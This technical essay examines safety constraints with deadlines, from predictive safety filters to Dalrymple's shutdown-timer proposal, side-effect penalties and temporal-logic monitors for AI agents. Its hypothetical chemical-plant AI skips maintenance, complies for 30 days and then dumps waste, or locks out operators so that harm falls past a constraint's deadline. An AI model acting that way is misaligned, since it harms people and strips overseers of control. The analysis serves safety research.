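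A *backup controller* avoids the need for a large invariant set. Before carrying out an action, the computer simulates what would happen if a simple emergency policy, such as full braking for the car, took over right afterward. If the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the emergency policy takes over now. Nobody has to certify this policy in advance, because the computer tests it in every round. According to the 2026 paper by Lunardi and colleagues, the simulation may have to be long, and a main controller not designed for safety can trigger the backup so often that the machine performs poorly. Finding a backup that works from most states can also be about as hard as finding a large invariant set.

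*Predictive safety filters* use planning to supervise another controller, which may be a neural network or a person. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, designed one for linear systems with disturbances. Given a proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$, it solves

$$\min\ \|a_{\text{prop}} - a_0\|$$

over all plans that start with $a_0$ and lead safely to a terminal set. If the proposal is itself the start of such a plan, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it chooses the closest action that is.

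Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 41 metres from the wall, and its learned driver proposes to hold speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave 39 metres, but the car needs 40 to stop. The filter instead brakes at about 2.5 m/s², the gentlest braking that leaves just enough room to stop. After that, the car must brake fully to avoid the wall. At 60 metres, the filter would not have intervened.

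Wabersich and Zeilinger prove safety in two ways. If the terminal set is invariant, the filter is recursively feasible by the argument above. If it is only a set from which a known controller can keep the system safe, the filter may fail to find a new plan. It then follows the rest of its last plan and switches to the known controller. A system can therefore be safe without recursive feasibility, as long as it keeps its last good plan until it has a new one.

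### Controllers with learned safe sets

The 2023 paper by Lunardi and colleagues uses a similar emergency procedure for robot arms, with a neural network that estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop. A conventional controller requires each plan to end in the set of states from which the network estimates the arm can stop. Their *receding-constraint* controller instead bases the requirement on the previous plan. If that plan entered the set at step 10, the new one has to enter it by step 9, which is always possible if the model is right. A penalty also encourages each plan to end in the set, and whenever one does, the requirement moves back towards the end of the horizon. If the requirement reaches the present, the arm abandons its task and follows an emergency path to a standstill.

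They tested five controllers on a simulated three-joint arm whose target lay very close to the limit of one joint. A safety margin reduced the speeds that the network considered safe by 2% or 10%. Out of 100 runs, these ended in a violation:

| Controller | 2% margin | 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the learned set | 31 | 31 |
| The same penalty, with emergency stop | 19 | 8 |
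| Strict terminal set, with emergency stop | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint, with emergency stop | 5 | 3 |

Using a penalty is a common way to keep a controller running when it cannot satisfy its terminal condition, but it lets the system leave the safe set and guarantees neither safety nor recursive feasibility. The penalty alone prevented nothing, and most of the improvement with a conventional terminal set came from the emergency stop.

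Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, went further by solving up to 35 planning problems at once. Each requires the arm to be in the learned set at a different step, and the controller uses the plan that is in the set at the latest step. They tested each setting in 500 runs. With a 2% margin, 13.4% of runs failed, and the emergency procedure failed in 91% of attempts. With a 15% margin, those rates fell to 1.8% and 37%. To the researchers' surprise, the arm also completed more tasks with the wider margin.

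In theory, the emergency procedure prevents all violations if the arm can stop from every state in the learned set and the computer finds the emergency path in time. The procedure's high failure rate suggests that the first condition often did not hold when the margin was narrow. The simulations assumed the second. The receding and parallel controllers had 5 milliseconds to find the path, but in the 2023 tests the receding controller's emergency calculation took up to 80 milliseconds. A real arm with that computer might therefore have failed more often. But the target was chosen to provoke failures, so ordinary tasks would probably cause fewer.

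For recursive feasibility, the 2023 theorem required only a set to which the system can always return within $N$ steps, not a control-invariant set. The car's set with the missing speeds qualifies for a 1-second horizon, since nine steps of full braking are enough to cross the gap. The 2026 paper by Lunardi and colleagues corrects a mistake in this theory, restates the requirements for the receding-constraint controller, and proves that a weaker condition is enough for the parallel controller. Lunardi and colleagues expect such sets to be easier to certify than invariant ones, and their measurements support this, but they have not tested it thoroughly. They report fewer violations than existing methods on a simulated six-joint arm, and they ran the receding-constraint controller on a real one.

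Versions of the parallel controller that need less computation solve only 4, 8 or 16 problems at once, and their guarantees depend on which steps they choose. Fontanari and colleagues show that one version keeps recursive feasibility under the original condition, because it always tries both the last step and the step that the previous plan makes possible. A version that spaces its steps evenly needs a somewhat stronger condition for the same guarantee. A third version, which tries the steps that came closest to satisfying the constraint in the previous round, loses the guarantee and performed worst in the tests.

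Other recent methods keep more of the guarantee by controlling how they approximate the set. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) builds its terminal set from sampled models of the system and proves recursive feasibility with confidence $1 - \delta$. Unlike a risk taken at every step, the risk $\delta$ does not grow with time, because it concerns whether the set is invariant for the real system. If the set is invariant, the shifted-plan argument holds forever. A more cautious terminal set removes this risk, but the controller works from fewer starting states.

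*Safe-by-Design* (Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis, 2025) replaces the set and the cost with polynomial approximations and shrinks the horizon to an instant, so that a spacecraft's small computer can handle the calculation. The controller keeps recursive feasibility and stability because the optimization that produces the polynomials also enforces the invariance condition. An approximate set can therefore be much smaller than the true one and still support a permanent guarantee, if there is a proof that the system can stay inside it.

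## Why an optimizer may push harm past the deadline

The chess program gave up pawns to delay the loss of its bishop because its search looked only a limited number of moves ahead. A safety constraint with a deadline can similarly lead any system that looks for the best plan to delay harm until after the deadline.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and must choose a plan for the coming month. With regular maintenance, the plant earns 10. Without it, the plant earns 12, but a pipe bursts on day 45. A safety constraint forbids any accident within 30 days. Both plans satisfy it, so the system picks the one that earns more and skips the maintenance. A 60-day constraint would have ruled that plan out.

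The system picks the plan that earns 2 more. It doesn't have to intend or hide the accident, and if its model ends on day 30, it doesn't even predict the accident.

So far the constraint has made no difference, since the system would have skipped the maintenance without it too. But suppose a third plan also runs the pipe above its rated pressure. This plan earns 13, and the pipe bursts on day 20. The system would choose this plan if it had no constraint. With the 30-day constraint, it chooses the plan that earns 12 instead, which moves the accident from day 20 to day 45. The delay may give the operators time to find the fault, but they may also stop looking for one after day 30.

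### When the best plan is a harmful one

An optimizer selects for late harm only if the plans that cause it tend to score higher on its objective. Suppose 100 plans pass the 30-day check and 10 of them cause harm later. If score is unrelated to harm, the highest-scoring plan has a 10% chance of being harmful, the same as a plan picked at random.

Now suppose that skipping precautions raises a plan's score by 2, so that each harmless plan scores a random amount between 0 and 10 and each harmful one between 2 and 12. If one plan in ten is harmful, the highest-scoring plan is harmful about 30% of the time when the system compares 10 plans, 91% when it compares 100, and almost 100% when it compares 1,000. The same constraint therefore gives less protection against a system that compares more plans. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect when a proxy is used in place of harm itself.

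Many precautions, such as maintenance, testing and spare capacity, cost money now and prevent damage later. In such cases, payoff and late harm are probably positively correlated. If harmful plans instead have lower payoffs, a harder search makes late harm less likely. That might be the case if the plant had to pay for expected damage in advance.

### Two different horizons

The constraint's horizon determines how long harm counts, and the objective's horizon determines how long earnings count. Engineers can set them separately. Suppose the system has four plans:

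| Plan | Earnings, days 1–30 | Earnings, days 31–60 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the plant | 10 | 10 | None |
| Skip maintenance | 12 | 5 | Pipe bursts on day 45 |
| Store waste, then dump it | 8 | 20 | River poisoned on day 50 |
| Lock out the operators | 9 | 14 | Accident that nobody can stop on day 70 |

If both horizons are 30 days, the system skips maintenance and earns 12. Nothing that happens in the second month affects what it earns, and the burst pipe is a by-product of saving money in the first.

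With a 60-day objective and a 30-day constraint, the optimizer stores the waste and then dumps it, for a total of 28. This combination is the most dangerous because the optimizer can gain from what happens after day 30, when nothing restricts it. It can benefit from complying for the first 30 days while preparing for what it will do afterward.

With a 30-day objective and a 60-day constraint, the system maintains the plant. Dumping the waste and skipping maintenance both violate the constraint, and locking out the operators has no net benefit within 30 days. The verifier also has to predict the second month. If the system stops on day 30, this may be easier than verifying two months of operation, because the verifier only has to predict the aftermath of the first.

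If both horizons are 60 days, the system locks out the operators and earns 23. The longer constraint still ends before the accident on day 70, and the longer objective makes lasting control worthwhile.

These choices depend on the numbers in the table. A 30-day objective would also favour locking out the operators if that earned more than 10 in the first month.

### A timer instead of an off switch

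Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, proposes giving AI systems a short-term objective in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), by building in a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. A system that people can switch off at any time may have a reason to stop them, because it can't add to its score once it is off. With a timer, the system's score doesn't depend on anything that happens after the timer expires. Gaining power that would only help after that point is therefore useless to it, and so is persuading people to let it run longer.

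The score also has to make the system stop on time. Suppose a task lasts 30 steps, and the system earns between 0 and 1 point per step but loses 3,000 points if it is still running afterward. A policy that stays on with probability $q$ scores at most $30 - 3{,}000q$ on average, while one that is certain to shut down scores at least 0. So if some policy can shut down with certainty, the highest-scoring policy stays on with probability at most 1%.

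In the full proposal, the main AI system would run for days at a time, and human operators would then decide whether to deploy it again. It would give most tasks to narrower systems with much shorter timers and would itself decide whether to redeploy them. The argument applies only to a system that optimizes the score its designers wrote. Training might produce a system with other goals, and Dalrymple would use formal verification to rule that out.

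The timer doesn't remove every reason to seek power. If operators might switch the system off on day 5, it can still gain by disabling the switch on day 2. Others with longer plans may also bargain with it. For example, a firm could help with today's task in exchange for access to the plant next year, and the system would lose nothing by agreeing.

A more serious objection is that a system with no stake in the future also has no reason to protect it. In the table, a 30-day objective stops the system from dumping waste or locking out the operators, but leads it to skip maintenance if the constraint also lasts 30 days. The time limit removes the system's reason to aim for later harm, but the system still has a reason to accept that harm as a by-product of meeting its objective.

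Dalrymple says that the timer lets people change course periodically only if the specification is good enough to keep most of them physically and mentally intact. A commenter on the post pointed out that a hostile AI could wait until a fixed period was over, and asked whether the system was supposed to prevent catastrophe forever or for a fixed time. The reply was "the latter", which apparently means a fixed time.

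### Penalties, caps and safe end states

*A list of core AI safety problems* also proposes penalizing the system for making the world diverge from the status quo, meaning what would have happened if no powerful AI system had acted. This can catch some late harm early, because its cause is often present before the deadline. In the tank example, the acid is in the tank from day 2 and the leak comes on day 40, so a comparison at day 30 would show the acid and the thinner wall. But the penalty depends on how different the world looks by day 30, not on how bad the consequences will be. A few millimetres of corrosion might bring a smaller penalty than 90 units of harmless water.

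Dalrymple also warns that a system penalized for divergence may take control of things unrelated to its task to make sure they go as predicted. He proposes treating human behaviour as uncertain without assigning exact probabilities, and scoring the system on the worst case. He argues that the system's best way to limit the largest possible divergence is then to leave people alone.

One commenter asked how he would define divergence, since almost anything a useful system does changes the future in many small ways. Another commenter replied that a time-limited plan is less likely to involve changing people's values, but didn't define divergence. That reply has the same weakness as the timer, because a system can change people's values even when it has no use for the change.

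The same post recommends capping the score, for example at a 98% probability of success, because a system can almost always gain a little more certainty by gaining power. A cap would also weaken selection for late harm. Suppose the system treats all scores of 8 or more as equally good and picks at random from the plans, among the 100 from before, that reach 8. On average, about 18 harmless plans and 4 harmful ones do, so the risk of a harmful choice falls from 91% to about 18%. The risk is still above 10% because harmful plans reach the cap more often.

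The *Safeguarded AI* thesis by Dalrymple compares outcomes for people instead of whole states of the world. Let $\omega$ stand for everything unknown about the world. An example specification in the thesis requires, in slightly simplified form,

$$\Pr_{\omega}\bigl[\text{someone is harmed under the AI but not under DoNothing}\bigr] < 10^{-4},$$

where both cases use the same $\omega$. If the acid injures a worker on day 40 who would otherwise have been fine, that injury counts, provided that the model runs to day 40.

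A longer horizon can weaken this kind of comparison. Suppose "harmed" means that a person dies at any time in the modelled period. Over 150 years, everyone now alive dies in both cases, so the specification would not count any killing of them as harm. The definition of harm therefore has to include when it happens. The comparison can also miss harm with two causes. If two AI systems each pour enough acid into the tank to destroy it, the leak would occur even if one of them had done nothing, so neither is responsible by this test.

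Redeployment creates a similar gap. Suppose the first system pours the acid and stops on day 30. If engineers then restart the comparison with doing nothing for its successor, doing nothing from that point still leads to the leak on day 40, so the leak doesn't count against the successor. It also happens too late to count against the first system.

Requiring a safe end state works better here. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guarantees over short periods can still be very useful, because the verifier only has to show that a conservative backup controller could still bring the system to safety. As with the terminal sets of predictive controllers, the guarantee depends on which states count as safe. A tank with acid in it on day 30 passes if the definition covers only the level in the tank, but fails if it also covers the tank's contents and the condition of the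 wall. Engineers therefore still have to work out what each state will lead to after the deadline, but they can do this once, when they define the safe states, rather than for every new plan.

Most of this remains a proposal. Dalrymple gave his whole plan about a 30% chance of working in time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* reports that timely international agreement on his approach has become less likely and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

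### How discounting shrinks late harm

Many learning systems have no deadline but give later events less weight, as Nayebi's agents do. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, harm that occurs 500 steps from now counts for

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7% of its size. Suppose a constraint limits total discounted harm to 10. A harm of size 1,000 would break this limit a hundred times over if it happened now. If it happens 459 or more steps from now, it satisfies the constraint.

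Under a deadline, a system gains from delaying harm only if the delay carries the harm past the deadline. Under a discounted constraint, every step of delay helps. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step reduces the weight of the same harm by 1%, so harm 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its full weight. Raising the factor to 0.999 moves that point to about 5,000 steps. The delay in real time depends on the length of a step. Five hundred steps take almost three weeks at one step per hour, but 50 seconds for a robot that takes ten steps per second.

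Discounting is convenient because it keeps the total finite when a system may run forever. It can also represent a 1% chance at each step that the system stops for good. That chance may be a sensible reason to discount the system's earnings, which end when it stops, but it is a poor reason to discount harm, since the pipe bursts whether or not the system is still running. Engineers can instead discount harm at a different rate from earnings, or not discount it at all.

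### Simulating what happens if the agent stops

Another approach charges a system for late harm at the moment it causes it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) developed a method of this kind in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. After each action, the computer simulates the future twice, once with that action and once with inaction in its place. In both simulations the agent does nothing from then on. If $s^a_k$ and $s^{\varnothing}_k$ are the two states after $k$ further steps, the penalty in simplified form is

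$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} d\bigl(s^a_k,\ s^{\varnothing}_k\bigr),$$

where $d$ measures the difference. Krakovna and colleagues measure it by how many states the agent could reach after inaction but can no longer reach as easily after the action. Researchers call these simulations inaction rollouts.

When the tank controller pours in the acid on day 2, the tank leaks on day 40 in one simulation and stays intact in the other. The controller receives the penalty on day 2, so it can't avoid it when the timer expires on day 30. The method also works for the original waste tank. Adding 3 units on day 34 overflows the tank and doing nothing doesn't, so the method penalizes that addition.

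Comparing each action with inaction at that moment also avoids a problem with comparing against inaction from the start. In one test, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. An agent penalized for differing from that outcome can rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

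*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) measures the difference another way. Its agent has additional goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and it receives a penalty when an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Even randomly generated goals made the agent more careful. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested the idea in worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. One random goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. The penalty can still miss harm to other people if the harm leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged.

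Inaction rollouts have a horizon too. If each simulation covers 30 days, the one that starts on day 2 ends on day 32, before the leak. The horizon moves forward with each action, which removes the advantage of acting just before a fixed deadline, but harm with a long enough delay still falls beyond it. Discounting within the simulation would again reduce the penalty for late effects.

The penalty also gives the agent no reason to repair damage it has already caused. Once the acid is in the tank, doing nothing leads to a leak. An agent that neutralizes the acid changes that outcome, so a penalty on all differences from it also applies to the repair. A penalty on losses alone neither punishes nor rewards the repair.

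Finally, doing nothing has to be a sensible standard of comparison. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, doing nothing may mean continuing at the same speed. The car then crashes in the comparison case too, so the penalty for failing to brake is zero.

### Fair lending rules and later credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that a fairness rule can harm the people it is meant to protect if each lending decision is judged only when it is made. The paper considers a lender that maximizes profit while following such a rule. One rule requires equal approval rates for two groups. Another requires this only for the people in each group who would repay.

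In their simulations with US credit scores, repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. If a borrower repays with probability $p$, the expected change is

$$75p - 150(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. Suppose the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. It then makes a profit only on borrowers with a $p$ above 80%. A rule that makes it lend to people at 70% raises their scores by 7.5 points on average. If the rule pushes the lender down to people at 60%, their scores fall by an average of 15 points.

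Liu and colleagues proved that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In this example, a lender free to maximize profit would not have lowered the average, because it would have lent only to people above 80%. But it might have refused many people whom a loan would have helped.

The lender would rather refuse the risky loans, but the fairness rule makes it grant them. In the chemical plant, by contrast, harmful plans scored higher on the optimizer's objective.

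Their model covered only one round of lending. In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds. A lender that equalized approval rates among people who would repay gave the disadvantaged group more loans over time, but the gap in credit scores grew wider than under a lender that only maximized profit. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) analysed the long-run outcome mathematically and found that the same rule can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on how people's qualifications respond to the decisions.

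These results depend on assumptions about how borrowers respond. In Liu and colleagues' model, for example, people who are refused a loan keep the same score, so the model leaves out any harm from lacking access to credit.

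## Writing specifications for totals, rates and long-run averages

The fairness rules in these simulations apply to one round of lending at a time, so they do not limit how far a group's scores may fall over many rounds. A limit on accumulated harm has to define what to add up and over what period. Similarly worded limits can permit very different harms, and some that look strict are impossible to enforce.

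### Temporal logic and running totals

Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic. Its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), starts with propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the pump is on". It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds four operators for time:

- $\bigcirc p$ (next): $p$ is true at the next step.
- $\Box p$ (always): $p$ is true now and at every later step.
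- $\Diamond p$ (eventually): $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$ (until): $q$ is true at some step, and $p$ is true at every step before it.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), "no bad state ever" is written $\Box\neg\text{bad}$. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies LTL to AI products. In one of its examples, a valid invoice must eventually lead to payment, however long that takes: $\Box(\text{invoice} \to \Diamond\,\text{paid})$.

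A computer can check a record against such a formula with a finite automaton, a machine that reads one step at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in, and this limits what LTL can count. Suppose a firm must never have felled more trees than it has planted, and each step records one tree planted or felled. If the firm starts by planting, an automaton with 1,000 states must be in the same state for at least two of the 1,001 totals from 0 to 1,000, perhaps 300 and 700. Felling 700 trees next would break the rule after 300 plantings but not after 700, yet the automaton gives the same result for both. A larger automaton fails in the same way at higher numbers, so no LTL formula can express the rule.

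A fixed cap on whole units is possible, because the automaton only has to count up to the cap. If $e$ means that a harmful event occurs, "at most two harmful events" is

$$\neg\Diamond\bigl(e \wedge \bigcirc\Diamond(e \wedge \bigcirc\Diamond e)\bigr).$$

Written this way, a cap of 100 would need 101 nested copies of $e$.

The usual remedy is an *accumulator*, a variable that makes the running total part of the state. If $h_t$ is the harm at step $t$, the accumulator is

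$$A_0 = 0,\qquad A_t = A_{t-1} + h_t,$$

and the specification shrinks to $\Box(A \le C)$, where $C$ is the cap. The hospital's running total of privacy loss is an accumulator. The waste tank needed no extra variable because its level already was one.

Accumulators make the model larger. An accumulator that counts whole units up to a cap of 100 has 102 possible values, the totals from 0 to 100 and "over the cap". Adding one to a model with 1,000 states increases it to 102,000 states. Three separate accumulators of this size would increase it to about a billion.

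### Totals, windows and averages

Four common limits differ in the period over which they add up harm:

- Total: $\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \le C$ for every $T$.
- Sliding window of $w$ steps: $\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} h_i \le C$ for every $t \ge w$.
- Fixed windows of $w$ steps: $\sum_{i=kw+1}^{(k+1)w} h_i \le C$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$
- Long-run average: $\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \le r$.

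The last formula uses the upper limit ($\limsup$) because a running average may never settle. If a plant alternates between no harm and 1 unit a day, and each period lasts twice as long as the one before, the average keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. The upper limit is the more cautious choice because it gives the higher value, two thirds. *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018) warns that comparing only upper or only lower limits can be misleading when the average does not settle.

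Suppose one plant leaks 1 unit of a chemical into a river every tenth day for 1,000 days. Another leaks 100 units on a single day and nothing on the other 999. Both leak 100 units in total, an average of 0.1 a day. But in its worst 30-day period, the first plant leaks 3 units and the second leaks 100.

If the river can break down 10 units a month, only the second plant is likely to kill the fish, and a cap of 10 units in any 30 days would forbid its spill. If the chemical is mercury, which stays in the sediment, the river ends up with 100 units either way. A window limit doesn't stop mercury from building up, because the first plant could leak at the same rate forever and reach 1,000 units after 10,000 days. Only a cap on the total prevents that, but a total cap of 100 units would allow the second plant's spill.

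Fixed windows also allow totals above the cap in short periods that cross from one window into the next. A cap of 10 units per calendar month permits 10 on 31 January and 10 more on 1 February, or 20 in two days. Outside leap years, the 30 days from 31 January to 1 March include days from three calendar months, so the same cap permits 30 units in 30 days.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for AI models with budgets of this kind. The gateway counts each user's spending by calendar day, week or month, and automatically lifts any block on a user when the next period starts. A user with only a monthly budget could spend all of it just before midnight on the last day of the month and all of the next month's budget just after. The gateway also offers per-minute limits, which could slow such a burst.

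Fixed windows are popular because they need only one counter. For a sliding window of 30 days, the monitor has to store the last 29 daily amounts so that it can subtract each one when it leaves the window. This is easy while the system is running, but a proof in advance may have to cover every possible history. If each daily amount is a whole number from 0 to 5, there are about $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ possible histories, although a low cap on the total makes most of them irrelevant.

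### Which limits a monitor can enforce

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider distinguished safety properties, whose violations always occur within finitely many steps, from *liveness* properties, which any finite record can be extended to satisfy. The invoice rule is a liveness property, since an unpaid invoice may be paid tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of this general kind combines a safety property and a liveness property.

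Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop the system it watches can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to stop a bad run after seeing a finite part of it, and it would stop every other run that begins the same way. So if it never stops an acceptable run, no run that begins that way can be acceptable.

Caps on totals and on both kinds of window are safety properties. Once a total capped at 100 reaches 101, nothing later can bring it back to 100. A limit on the long-run average is a liveness property, although it sounds like a cap. If a plant leaks a million units on its first day and never leaks again, its average falls below 0.1 units a day after ten million days and keeps falling towards zero. No finite record can violate the limit, so a monitor watching for violations would never stop the plant.

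*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor for AI agents that handles both kinds of property. ContrAgent blocks the first call that breaks a cap. A duty to send a confirmation after every refund stays pending until the agent sends it, and counts as failed if the session ends first. An average over a whole session can likewise be checked when the session ends, but by then the harm has occurred.

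An engineer can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the average. One option is a leaky bucket, an accumulator that drains at a steady rate $r$ and must never exceed a level $b$:

$$x_t = \max(0,\ x_{t-1} - r) + h_t \le b.$$

The bucket limit is a safety property, and checking it requires storing only one number. It limits the long-run average harm to $r$ per day and the total harm in any $w$ consecutive days to $b + r(w-1)$. With $r = 0.1$ and $b = 7$, harm in any 30 consecutive days cannot exceed 9.9 units. The plant that leaks 1 unit every tenth day never raises the bucket's level above 1. The spill of 100 units breaks the limit immediately.

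To enforce any cap, the monitor must also be able to determine, before an action happens, how much it will add. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, describes a proxy that receives the cost of a call only after the call returns. The proxy then rejects the next call, but the one that exceeded the limit has already gone through. The paper reports no overshoot in 90 test runs of its own method, which reserves the money before each call.

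*Agent libOS* (2026) reserves the maximum number of tokens each call to a language model may use, then corrects the figure afterward. It also counts each process's use against every process above it in the chain that created it, so an agent gains no extra budget by starting helpers. Reserving the maximum works for tokens because developers can set one, but nobody has a comparable figure for the harm a message might do.

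### Proving in advance that a total stays within its limit

A monitor stops a system at the cap, but an engineer may want to know beforehand whether the system would ever reach it. If the model is finite and harm comes in non-negative whole units, the engineer can find out with ordinary model checking by adding an accumulator to the model. The accumulator stops counting just above the cap, so the model stays finite, though it becomes larger and takes longer to check.

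The problem becomes much harder when totals can rise and fall without limit, as in the tree example. In *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values* (2014), Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues added statements about sums and averages to several temporal logics. They proved that checking LTL with statements about the total so far is undecidable, even for a finite system. The reason is again the halting problem, since two unlimited counters can imitate any computer program. *Verifying linear temporal specifications of constant-rate multi-mode systems* (2023) shows that checking is also undecidable for systems whose quantities rise or fall at a constant rate in each mode, even for formulas that use only "always" and "or".

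Boker and colleagues also found combinations that remain decidable. One is a simple logic that can express whether the system can ever reach a state where the total exceeds a given number. Another is LTL with statements about the long-run average of the whole run. In a finite model, the highest possible long-run average is that of the worst loop the system can repeat, and a computer can find that loop. So a computer may be able to prove from a model that a system stays within a limit, even if no monitor can enforce that limit. Discounted versions of LTL can also be decidable, according to *Discounting in LTL* (2014), but they give little weight to late harm.

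Random events call for limits on probabilities or expected values. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action earns a reward and leads to the next state with known probabilities. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the planner looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t R_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t h_t\Bigr] \le C,$$

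where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value under that policy. For standard finite models, linear programming solves this efficiently, which has made it a common way to write safety limits for learning systems.

However, this constraint limits the average harm over many runs, not the harm in any one run. Suppose one plan earns a reward of 10 and does no harm, while another earns 20 and causes 100 units of harm. If the limit is 10 units, the best policy chooses the harmful plan 10% of the time and earns 11 on average. Its average harm is exactly 10 units, so it satisfies the constraint even though one run in ten causes 100 units.

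Probabilistic reward logics can express both kinds of limit. In notation close to that of PRISM, a widely used model checker, an engineer could write either of these:

- $\mathrm{R}_{\le 10}[\mathrm{C}^{\le 30}]$: the expected harm over the next 30 steps is at most 10.
- $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\Box(A \le 10)]$: with probability at least 99%, the running total never exceeds 10.

If both plans finish within 30 steps, the policy that mixes them satisfies the first formula but not the second. Both formulas are decidable for finite models, but the second needs the accumulator. A cap of a million units takes only seven digits to write, but it multiplies the number of states by about a million.

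### What to count, and Nayebi's control meter

For an AI system, deciding what $h_t$ should measure can be harder than choosing the period. Money, computing time and tool calls have clear units and can be summed, but permissions are harder to total. Granting the same access twice changes nothing, while two permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, like the cargo and destination of the secret flight. The permissions an agent holds at once may also matter more than the number it has ever had.

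Influence has no agreed unit. Counting the messages an agent sends or the people it reaches would give ten appointment reminders the same weight as ten manipulative messages.

Nayebi proposes a way to count lost human control. His corrigible agents have a meter $L_t$ that runs from 0, which represents full human control, to 1, which represents none:

$$L_{t+1} = \min\{1,\ L_t + \eta(a_t) + \xi_t\}.$$

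Designers assign each action a risk $\eta(a_t)$ of zero or more, and $\xi_t$ is random noise that averages zero. An agent may not take an action that raises the expected meter reading above what doing nothing would give. Nayebi proves that if the agent follows this and his other rules for $T$ rounds, the probability that the meter ever exceeds $\lambda$ is at most

$$e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}.$$

This bound is almost uninformative. For $\lambda = 1$ and $T = 100$ it is 0.995, although the true probability is zero because the meter cannot exceed 1. Even for a single round, the bound is at least 0.6 at every level on the meter, and it approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. The bound is this weak because the formula allows for the meter to move by a full unit in every round.

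The supermartingale bound from the section on neural networks is much stronger. If the meter starts at 0.01, never falls below 0 and never rises on average, its chance of ever reaching 0.5 is at most 2%. But Nayebi starts the meter at 0, and a quantity that starts at 0, cannot go lower and never rises on average must stay at 0. His assumptions therefore rule out the gradual loss of control that he introduced the meter to represent.

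The rule about actions has the same effect. Doing nothing has a risk of 0, so the agent may not take any action with a positive risk unless the meter is already so high that the action cannot raise it. The rule bans each small risk individually instead of limiting their total. Designers who want to allow some risk could instead cap the sum of $\eta(a_t)$ at, say, 0.2, which would permit 200 actions with a risk of 0.001 each. A monitor can enforce that cap without any probability theory.

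The cap would still depend on how well actions are scored. People may stay in control if an agent deletes a backup account or changes the main password, but doing both could lock them out. Adding up a fixed score for each action leaves out this combined effect. Since no action has a negative score, returning access to people also doesn't lower the total.

### Rule languages for AI agents

Several recent languages let developers write rules about a sequence of tool calls, the requests through which an AI agent uses other software. ContrAgent combines LTL for finite records with counters kept outside the automaton. Its rules can require a policy check before any refund, forbid changes to a file after a money-laundering check, or allow at most two transfers. Xiao and colleagues constructed four violations in which every call was legitimate on its own. ContrAgent caught all four, while a guard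 that checks each call separately would miss them by design.

ContrAgent's published list of conditions includes the number of calls to a tool, the total number of tokens and the time since an event. It has no condition for an amount summed over several calls or for harm within a sliding window. A developer could limit each refund to $42 and the number of refunds to five, which limits the total to $210. Capping the total directly at $100 would require a new counter.

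Other languages cover less, according to their competitors. Xiao and colleagues say that FORGE (2026) can make an action depend on earlier ones but cannot require a follow-up, and that Invariant Guardrails (2025) matches patterns of calls without formally defining what its rules mean. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that rules in Progent (2025) apply only to individual calls, so a language model has to rewrite them as the task proceeds.

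Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label events in the record and a conventional program to check the labels against an LTL formula. One of their example rules forbids transactions that exceed an account's daily limit. LTL can treat "exceeds the daily limit" only as a label that is true or false, so the labelling step has to add up the transactions. They found in experiments that language models become less accurate at judging sequences as the relevant events lie further apart. It would therefore be safer to have ordinary code compute the total.

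Rules about rates also need to measure elapsed time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares monitors on simulated medical evacuations. The reference monitor found violations at six points. DejaVu, running without time windows, found five. It missed the sixth because every clearance was in place and only the elapsed time was wrong. MonPoly, which supports time windows, could handle the full specification.

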